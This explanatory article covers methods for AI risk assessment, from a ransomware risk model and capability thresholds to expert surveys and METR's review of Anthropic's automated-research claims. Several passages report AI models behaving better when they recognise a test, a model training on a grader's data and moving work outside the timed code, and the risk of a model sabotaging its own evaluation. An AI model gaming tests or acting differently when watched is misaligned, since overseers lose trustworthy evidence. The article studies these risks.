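# Combining quantitative AI risk indicators with expert panels, scenarios and red-team tests

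## Risk indicators, thresholds and qualitative methods

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI model could cause and how likely that harm is, so that a developer or regulator can decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Much of the evidence comes from scored tests. When no test exists, or the score is no longer enough to decide, assessors also use expert judgment, written scenarios, adversarial testing and comparisons with better-known risks. Nuclear engineers have combined calculation and judgment in this way for about half a century.

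Suppose a developer has trained a new model and must decide whether it would let a moderately skilled criminal group carry out more ransomware attacks on small firms. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developer's only evidence is the model's benchmark scores, which measure the share of tasks it solved in a fixed set of hacking exercises.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), produced for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, models nine attack scenarios, one of which resembles this case. A scenario is a stated sequence of events leading from a source of danger to a harm. In this scenario, the attackers are at the third of five levels of skill and resources, which range from hobbyists to the most capable states. They get in through a flaw in an internet-facing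 application, steal the firm's data and lock it, and demand money on both counts.

### From a score to a risk

The harm in this case is money: ransoms, lost trade, the cost of rebuilding systems. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period. Risk is the combination of the two, a definition that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take over from international safety standards. To put a figure on it, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often attacks start by the chance that an attack runs to its end and by the harm it then does. Splitting the frequency into the number of groups and the attempts each one makes gives four risk factors, a risk factor being any quantity in a scenario that someone has to estimate:

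expected yearly harm = groups × attempts per group per year × probability of success × harm per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. Multiplying these factors gives an expected harm of $20 million a year. This is the baseline risk, the estimated risk without the AI assistance in question. If the new model raises the success rate to 3% and the attempts per group to 80, the expected harm rises to $48 million a year. Uplift is the change that AI assistance causes, either in one factor or in the total. Here the total uplift is $28 million a year. The higher success rate alone would add $10 million and the extra attempts alone would add $12 million, so an assessor who estimated the two effects separately and added them would underestimate the combined effect.

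This calculation does not include the benchmark score. The score is a risk indicator, a measured quantity used as evidence about a risk that it does not measure directly. To connect the two, someone has to judge how a model with a given score would affect the success rate or the number of attempts, and making that judgment is most of the difficulty of the subject.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. Developers have mostly fixed theirs in terms of what a model can do, which makes them capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two for cyber operations, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development too. (The framework is in flux: according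 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it in August 2026.)

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For cybercrime, Koessler and her co-authors suggest a threshold under which the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. No major developer has set values for X and Y. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' cyber thresholds and finds that OpenAI's High level depends on whether a model has a capability that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome, "additional expected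 harm at severe scale", without a figure for "severe". The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 contains no cyber threshold.

Capability thresholds are practical because developers can test for them, but capability is only one input to the risk. The number of groups willing to attack, small firms' defences and the model's safeguards can also change the yearly loss, even if the capability score stays the same. Koessler and colleagues propose to decide how much risk is acceptable, model the paths to harm, and use that risk model to find the capability at which risk would pass the limit. That capability then becomes the working threshold. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this might work. Experts would name the cybersecurity task that a model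 must master before a crime group's odds of getting malware into a large listed company rise by ten percentage points. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, one built from such tasks would have a real-world meaning from the start.

### What the indicators measure

Benchmarks measure the model working alone on fixed tasks. Cybench, one of the two that the SaferAI team used, consists of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a prepared target. It rates each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 solved about 60% the following year. Such scores stop being informative at saturation, when models score too near the maximum to be told apart. The other benchmark, BountyBench, uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers, and a model must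 detect, exploit or repair them. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive an employee, which matters in several of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues still used the scores for such steps, assuming that skill at one kind of task gives some indication of skill at another, and they list this among the limitations.

Uplift studies compare people working on a task with an AI model against a control group working without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better still, so the users were not getting all the help available. A randomised trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance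 on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found that access to a model reduced the time and number of attempts novices needed for cell culture, but that participants who used the models more did not perform better. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model helps an untrained user, and a trial with untrained users can understate how much it would help a practised one.

Both studies concern biology, and although their figures don't transfer to ransomware, their design does. A developer could have professional security testers attack a mock small-firm network, half of them with the new model and half without it, and count the break-ins. Criminals' skills and patience may differ from the testers', but the result would be far more direct evidence of the success rate than a Cybench score is.

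Incident counts measure harm that has already happened and been reported. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. Anterola and colleagues treat this loss figure as a lower bound and compare it with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Underreporting does not explain the whole thirtyfold gap, since the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. Incident counts are the natural basis for estimating baseline risk, but they contain no direct information about a model that has not been released.

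### Numbers, bands and words

Drawing on an international standard, Koessler and her co-authors describe three forms of assessment. A quantitative assessment gives numbers, such as a 3% chance that an attempt succeeds. A semi-quantitative one uses ordered bands, such as 1–5%. A qualitative one uses categories such as "likely" or "severe". The bands can be very wide. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and others that has ten risk levels and combines probability bands spanning orders of magnitude with grades of harm from marginal to globally catastrophic.

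Quantitative predictions are useful because they can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its makers know the model needs correcting. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. But a number can look more certain than the evidence justifies, and the SaferAI team advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

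In a looser sense, "qualitative" also describes evidence that comes from judgment rather than measurement. Such evidence can still be numerical, and confusing its source with its form makes expert judgment look vaguer than it has to be. For one of the nine scenarios, the SaferAI researchers asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate each risk factor at given benchmark scores, and the specialists replied with figures and confidence intervals.

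The reverse also happens, when measurements are used to assign a verbal category. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that test results for its forthcoming model Astra, together with expert assessments, meant the company could not rule out Critical capability. Three and a half weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That may be enough for a decision about safeguards, but it doesn't show how many more small firms would lose their files, because small firms are seldom well protected and a far weaker model might already suffice against them.

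Four methods help to close that gap. A structured scenario lays out the steps from the model to the harm, showing which factors need an estimate. An expert panel estimates the factors that nobody has measured through expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining experts' estimates and their uncertainty. A red-team boundary test is an adversarial search for the conditions under which the behaviour of a model or safeguard becomes unacceptable, such as the wording at which a model stops refusing to write ransomware. A comparison with an earlier model, or with a risk of known size, gives the estimate a reference point.

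Estimates from such sources carry epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance variation in attacks from year to year. The SaferAI team used Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through to its result. A computer draws a value for each risk factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses. An assessor can then report uncertainty bounds, which give the ends of a range and the probability that it contains the true value. The reliability of that range depends on the experts' calibration, which is how well the probabilities they assign to statements match how often those statements turn out to be true. Organisers can test calibration with seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know.

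### The methods before AI

The oldest of these procedures came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described a way of drawing a reliable consensus from a group through repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback. Even in this first application, the experts gave numerical estimates, in this case of bomb requirements. A chart reproduced by Sustainability Methods, an online guide to research methods, shows that their estimates converged from round to round. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, named the three features that still define the Delphi method: answers are anonymous, each round begins with a summary of the last, and a statistic expresses the group's opinion.

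Dalkey also reported that opinions usually converged, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since people can agree on a wrong figure. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaire techniques. The SaferAI panel followed a later variant, the IDEA protocol, which has four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

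The scenario methods come from nuclear engineering. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial mishap and branches forward according to whether each safety system works or fails. Analysts can calculate how often each outcome should occur by assigning a probability to every branch.

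The 1975 study lacked a comprehensive analysis of its uncertainty, and a review committee criticised the study in 1978. The regulator's next major assessment, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and used a new procedure for expert judgment. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* presents that procedure as a response to the criticism and counts it among the assessment's major contributions. Experts gave formal, documented judgments on the issues likely to matter most for the risk. These judgments became part of the risk calculation and made a comprehensive uncertainty analysis possible.

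AI companies were late to adopt these tools. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommended the Delphi method and risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood against consequence. Adoption since then has been partial. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what good AI risk modelling is, even though European rules already call for "state of the art" methods. They also doubt that the nuclear approach can be applied to AI unchanged, because a reactor's failures are largely identifiable in advance, while a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings. Ransomware is one of the easier cases in this respect, because defenders have catalogued the steps of such attacks for years.

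### The Oxford order of preference

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, brought together a group of experts to consider, among other questions, how far assessors should try to quantify risk. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), discusses categories of expected harm, each tied in advance to the safeguards that a system in it must have. Thresholds separate these tiers, and the memo ranks three ways of setting them.

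The memo uses quantitative tiers wherever the risk allows them. Their boundaries are defined as an X% chance of harm Y, so a high chance of minor harm and a small chance of serious harm can fall in the same tier. Where the nature of the risk rules out measurement, or the error bars would be unacceptably large, the memo uses scenario-based tiers. The assessor picks a representative set of harmful scenarios. The top tier is reached if one of them occurs in full, and a lower tier if it occurs in part. Capability-based tiers are the last option, for risks that neither method can handle. Capability tests are simple to run, but they show only the minimum a model can do, since a better prompt or better tools may bring out more, and they do not show what happens if a safeguard fails.

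The memo uses cyber risk as its example for the first option. The field has a long record that can provide a baseline, and existing reporting systems pick up many attacks. Minor harms, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, will probably appear before major ones, because attackers can exploit weak systems before hardened ones.

Current practice runs in nearly the opposite order, relying mostly on capability thresholds. Koessler and her co-authors make a reasonable case for this. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Both positions call for an explicit estimate of harm behind the threshold, but they differ on whether that estimate is yet good enough to trigger action by itself. In the ransomware case, the evidence favours making the estimate but treating it with suspicion, because the baseline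 is supported by data while the uplift rests largely on judgment. The Oxford memo addresses such uncertainty with a safety buffer, a margin that puts borderline systems in the higher tier and grows with the likely measurement error and the severity of the tier. If the limit were an extra $30 million a year, the invented estimate of $28 million would fall just below it, but a developer that applied a buffer would act as though the model had crossed it.

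## When an indicator no longer settles the question

If the new model in the ransomware example solved every Cybench task, the developer would know that its hacking skill is at least at the level of the hardest task, but not how far above. Real models have reached this point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's tests and safeguards released with it in February 2026, reported a Cybench score of about 100%, counting a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model had solved all 35 tasks Anthropic ran, in every one of ten attempts.

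### Why a perfect score sets no upper limit

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have nearly the same Cybench score but very different abilities. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic turned this task into a formal test, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. It could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not every time.

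Item response theory, a statistical method for scoring tests, shows why Cybench could not reveal this gap. In a common version, the chance that a model solves a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. Normally a model's failures keep the estimate of θ down. If there are no failures, every increase in θ makes the observed results more probable, so the data set a lower limit on ability and no upper one. Even the success rate on tasks of the same kind stays a little uncertain. A model able to solve 92% of them would solve 35 randomly chosen ones about one time in 20.

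Pooling many tests can still leave a model's capability uncertain. Anthropic used item response theory to combine results from hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models into one capability index. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position on the index had wide error bars.

### Other ways an indicator fails

An indicator can rise while the thing it stands for does not. On a set of automated biology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 0.52. Anthropic also had PhD-level specialists write a difficult virology protocol with help from one of the two models. Those using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. The comparison is imperfect because the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four. Still, someone who saw only the question scores would have expected the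 newer model's users to make fewer errors.

Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers looked for this in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test and then repeating their audits of its behaviour. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes their finding that misbehaviour increased modestly in some forms, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while other results changed little. In the ransomware case, a refusal rate measured in a test may therefore overstate how often the model would refuse a real criminal.

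Models can also cheat. In a forecasting exercise, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them. In another, it moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic excluded such runs and had people check the highest scores.

Sometimes the score is sound but its uncertainty range includes the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 estimating how much faster the company's models were improving. The threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1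 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure fell to 1.4 once METR included other developers' models. More data could narrow the confidence interval but would not show which analysis is right.

The remaining failure is a lack of data on the harm itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. To turn that into a risk estimate, an assessor would need to know how many groups try each year and how often they succeed. Past attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties, so there is very little data for this calculation, much less than there is for ransomware.

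### Checks before relying on a score

Each of these failures suggests a check that an assessor can make before deciding whether to look for other evidence.

1. Compare the score with the test's maximum and with the scores of models known to be weaker. If a weaker model does about as well, the test can no longer measure the difference.
2. Find out whether anyone has measured the link between the score and the real task. For ransomware, a trial on a mock company network could supply that link.
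3. Read the records of the test for signs that the model recognised it or cheated, and repeat part of it in a more realistic setting. It also matters who built the test. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it, under time pressure, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit such a position.
4. Mark the threshold on the uncertainty interval, then redo the calculation with other defensible choices. If the threshold falls inside either range, the score alone cannot decide the matter.
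5. Look for records of the harm. If there are none, someone has to estimate the baseline risk.

A score that fails a check may still be useful for a narrower purpose. If a test contains only tasks that an attacker would have to master, a low score is good evidence that the model could not replace that attacker, although a high score would be weak evidence that it could. This holds only if the model was tested with good tools, and the next case shows how much the tools can matter.

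### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included a threshold called AI R&D-4 until February 2026. A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic feared that such a model could speed up AI progress until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. It had built a set of research tasks to show when a model was below the threshold, reasoning that a model that failed most of them could not do a junior researcher's job.

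Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, and 427-fold with an experimental one. On a collection of scaled-down research projects it scored 0.61, and only a score below 0.60 would have ruled the threshold out. It fell short when writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the complex tests and needed 90%. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided useful evidence and based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

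Sixteen people answered the survey question on whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as that the model probably could not manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final count of people who answered yes as zero out of 16.

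Anthropic set no numerical rule for interpreting the survey, but wrote that it would "broadly expect" a model past the threshold to receive many affirmative answers across most or all areas of its work. The survey was one input for the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the determination with the chief executive. Anthropic's stated rule for Opus 4.5 was that most respondents had to think the model could not automate a junior researcher's job, and most had to put their own productivity gain below threefold. That rule was lenient, because a large minority could have disagreed without changing the outcome, but Anthropic had set it before the answers came in.

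Previous surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This one deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff, though some of them may have known less about what the model could do. Estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Respondents thought the model had the "raw power" for much of a junior researcher's work but lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases.

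Anthropic described the case for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it prepared the report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, covering the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic went further in its February risk report, using the survey, the test results and a rough look at the pace of progress to support the claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was "very low".

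### METR's objections

METR examined that claim in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this.

METR's most damaging criticism of the survey is that its lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The published result would have been the same whether every respondent privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%, and those are very different findings for a threshold meant to guard against catastrophe. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

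METR also objected to the follow-up because Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. Such a procedure can only lower the count of worrying answers, and people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR treated this as a minor issue. It had seen summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the respondents hard. A formal elicitation would have involved asking everyone the same questions again.

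The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small number of responses, sixteen, to be minor problems, but it considered calibration a significant one. Because of its own randomised trials of programmers, METR doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It was especially doubtful about predictions of what a model could do with better tools when respondents had spent little time with the model.

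Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, AI progress could speed up dramatically without full automation, for instance if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other field, including weapons development, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted evidence.

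In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. One of the five people the company contacted had never directly answered the question. The correct result after the follow-up was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. Anthropic explained in correspondence that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct the count in a revised report and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, and it wrote an updated review on that assumption.

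METR reached its conclusion differently, relying on its own tests of the model and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. The result is reassuring for Opus 4.6, but some of the evidence behind it only exists after a release. METR was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not ask for any redactions.

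### From a survey to a stated judgment

Anthropic had changed the threshold by the time it assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026. A model now crossed the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition addresses METR's point about partial automation.

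Anthropic ran the survey again, with 18 people, but gave it a smaller role. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of scaffolding work. The company suspected a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had before, but held none this time. The answers are therefore unedited and easier to interpret, but the sample is still small and the question still coarse.

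Anthropic used its capability index to measure the pace of progress. The rate of improvement after a break in the trend was 1.86 to 4.3 times the rate before it, depending on which earlier model marked the break. Nearly all of that range is above a doubling, so the company's argument rested on what had caused the speedup. Staff told interviewers that people had made the advances behind it without significant help from AI. Any help that did occur would have come from older models, since Mythos Preview could only affect its successors. When the company looked into early reports of major discoveries by the model, the discoveries turned out to be smaller than first reported.

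The other part of the argument is quantitative. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, which the model does not supply. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about fortyfold. If the pace of progress is proportional to a constant power of productivity, that estimate implies a power of about 0.19, and the observed gain would speed up progress by only about 30%. If the power were 0.5, the fourfold gain would already double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on this power, which is difficult to measure, and on staff's estimates of their own productivity, which METR had given reasons to distrust.

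Anthropic based the decision mainly on its daily experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. It called this "a qualitative judgment made by our Responsible Scaling Officer" and conceded that the basis was hard to show to outsiders. To illustrate it, the company published examples of the model's poor work. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

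The cards that followed over the summer used similar language. In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "well below" its human engineers and on the expected trend. In July it described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its researchers, and in September it again judged Mythos 5.1 well below them. These statements address replacement more directly than acceleration, which was becoming hard to rule out.

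In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

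The estimate of 1.9 comes from a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers acceleration from all causes, while the threshold counts only the part due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives about 1.7 times the old pace, with a range from 1.4 to 2.4 if the 80% is exact. The threshold is still inside that range. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

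For the November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, outside assessment had partly replaced the survey. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR (2026) tested the model before release, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it "unlikely", with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR had recorded these views in September, and it referred readers to its later, fuller assessment. The word "unlikely" has the same weakness as the survey's lowest answer option, since it could mean 40% or 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in a section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here", was much harsher about how Anthropic's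 card handled the issue.

By comparison, OpenAI found that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold. Experts contributed to that decision too, but testers can observe what the threshold describes, which is a model finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A few clear successes are enough to show that a model can do this. Anthropic was trying to show that its models could not yet do something, so it would have needed difficult tests that they still failed.

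## Building structured scenarios

OpenAI found that Astra can break into well-protected systems. Before they can estimate the risk, assessors must also settle who would use that ability, whom they would attack and how much damage they would do. They do this by writing a scenario specific enough for someone to put a number on each part. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call this scenario building and treat it as one half of risk modelling, the other being the estimate itself. They argue that estimates give an incomplete picture of the risk without scenarios, but are needed to weigh that risk against the cost of reducing it.

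### Choosing the scenarios

The risk that AI will help criminals hack is too broad to estimate. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues divide it by attacker, target and type of attack. They take the attackers from the five-level scale of skill and resources, the targets from government lists of critical sectors such as healthcare and energy, and the types of attack from a study of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. Five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven types of attack make 560 combinations.

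A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team cannot model every one in detail. It shortens the list by favouring attacks that have been common in the past and dropping implausible pairings, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. It also considers whether AI could make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often, or make a new kind of attack possible. When Murray and colleagues applied the method to cybercrime, they also removed near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to make no real difference.

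The remaining nine scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. Within two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim: ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The team included these pairs to see whether AI would let attackers take on bigger targets.

The existing categories did not always fit. For instance, the incident study listed phishing as a type of attack, but phishing is only one step, and the damage depends on what the attacker does next. The team had to define complete attacks with the help of specialists, so the nine scenarios are not a subset of the original 560. Because the team kept only scenarios where it expected AI to matter, the average uplift across the nine is not an estimate of AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

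### Breaking down the ransomware scenario

The small-firm ransomware scenario begins by describing the attackers and victims, so that everyone estimating a number has the same attack in mind. The attackers are a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million. They are "affiliates", who use ransomware from a larger criminal organisation and pay it a share of the ransoms. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees, yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and reasonable basic security.

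Murray and colleagues had no count of such groups, so they estimated the number by narrowing down a larger population. They assumed eight ransomware suppliers with 50 to 150 affiliates each, 700 in all, and took about 200 of these to be groups of the right size and skill. They assumed that 40% of the 200 attack firms of this size, which leaves 80. Of those, 40% both steal and lock the data, which leaves 32, and 29% of the 32 get in through a software flaw. This gives an estimate of about ten groups, with a range from one to 40.

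Several of these numbers are open to dispute, but the breakdown lets critics see which ones to challenge. The same report mentions about 80 active suppliers but counts the affiliates of only eight. For the share of groups that both steal and lock data, the team used the source whose figure was easiest to apply, although other sources had found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. A share of 90% would have given 21 groups instead of ten.

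The team estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways. The time an attack takes suggested a limit of about 150 a year. Dividing known successes per criminal by an assumed success rate of 10% suggested 350. The third estimate, based on how often a gang must collect a ransom to stay together, was 400. The team settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. However, the success rate in the finished model is 6.4%, not 10%. At that rate, the second and third approaches give about 550 and 625 attempts, which are above the top of the range.

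To estimate the success rate, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They treated scanning for targets and obtaining tools as certain to succeed, because a small firm can do almost nothing to prevent them. They estimated the chance of success for each other tactic assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

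| Step | Most likely chance of success | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find valuable data and systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
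| Lock the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the nine middle values gives the 6.4%. A further estimate, that 30% of victims pay, is used to calculate the damage instead. Those who pay spend $550,000 on average, which is $165,000 when averaged over all successful attacks. Recovery costs another $650,000 per attack, so most of the harm does not depend on whether the victim pays. The most likely values imply about 128 successful attacks and $104 million in losses a year, but a proper estimate also has to include the ranges in the calculation.

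### Fault trees, event trees and STPA

The simplest kind of scenario is a list of steps that must all succeed. Real attacks often have alternative routes, which analysts represent with trees.

For a fault tree, the analyst works backward from a harm, such as a firm losing its files for good. This happens if the attacker locks the files and the backups fail. The backups fail if the attacker can reach them or if they turn out to be unusable. Where every condition is necessary, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. Where any one of several independent conditions is enough, the formula is

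P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the attacker can reach the backups in half of all cases and the backups are unusable in a fifth, the probability that the backups fail is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. If the attacker has a 10% chance of locking the files, the firm has a 6% chance of losing them for good.

Murray and colleagues add a third kind of connection for routes that exclude each other. A thief might smuggle data out in disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure. If the two routes have success chances of 30% and 40%, the formula above would give 58%, while a thief who must choose one has at most a 40% chance.

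An event tree starts with one event and traces the outcomes that could follow. In a hypothetical example, attackers break into 1,000 firms. Security software stops them at 500. At another 300, staff notice in time and each firm loses only one machine. The attackers lock everything at the remaining 200, of which 80 restore their files from an isolated backup and 120 cannot. The tree gives a 12% chance of the worst outcome and shows how often the milder ones occur.

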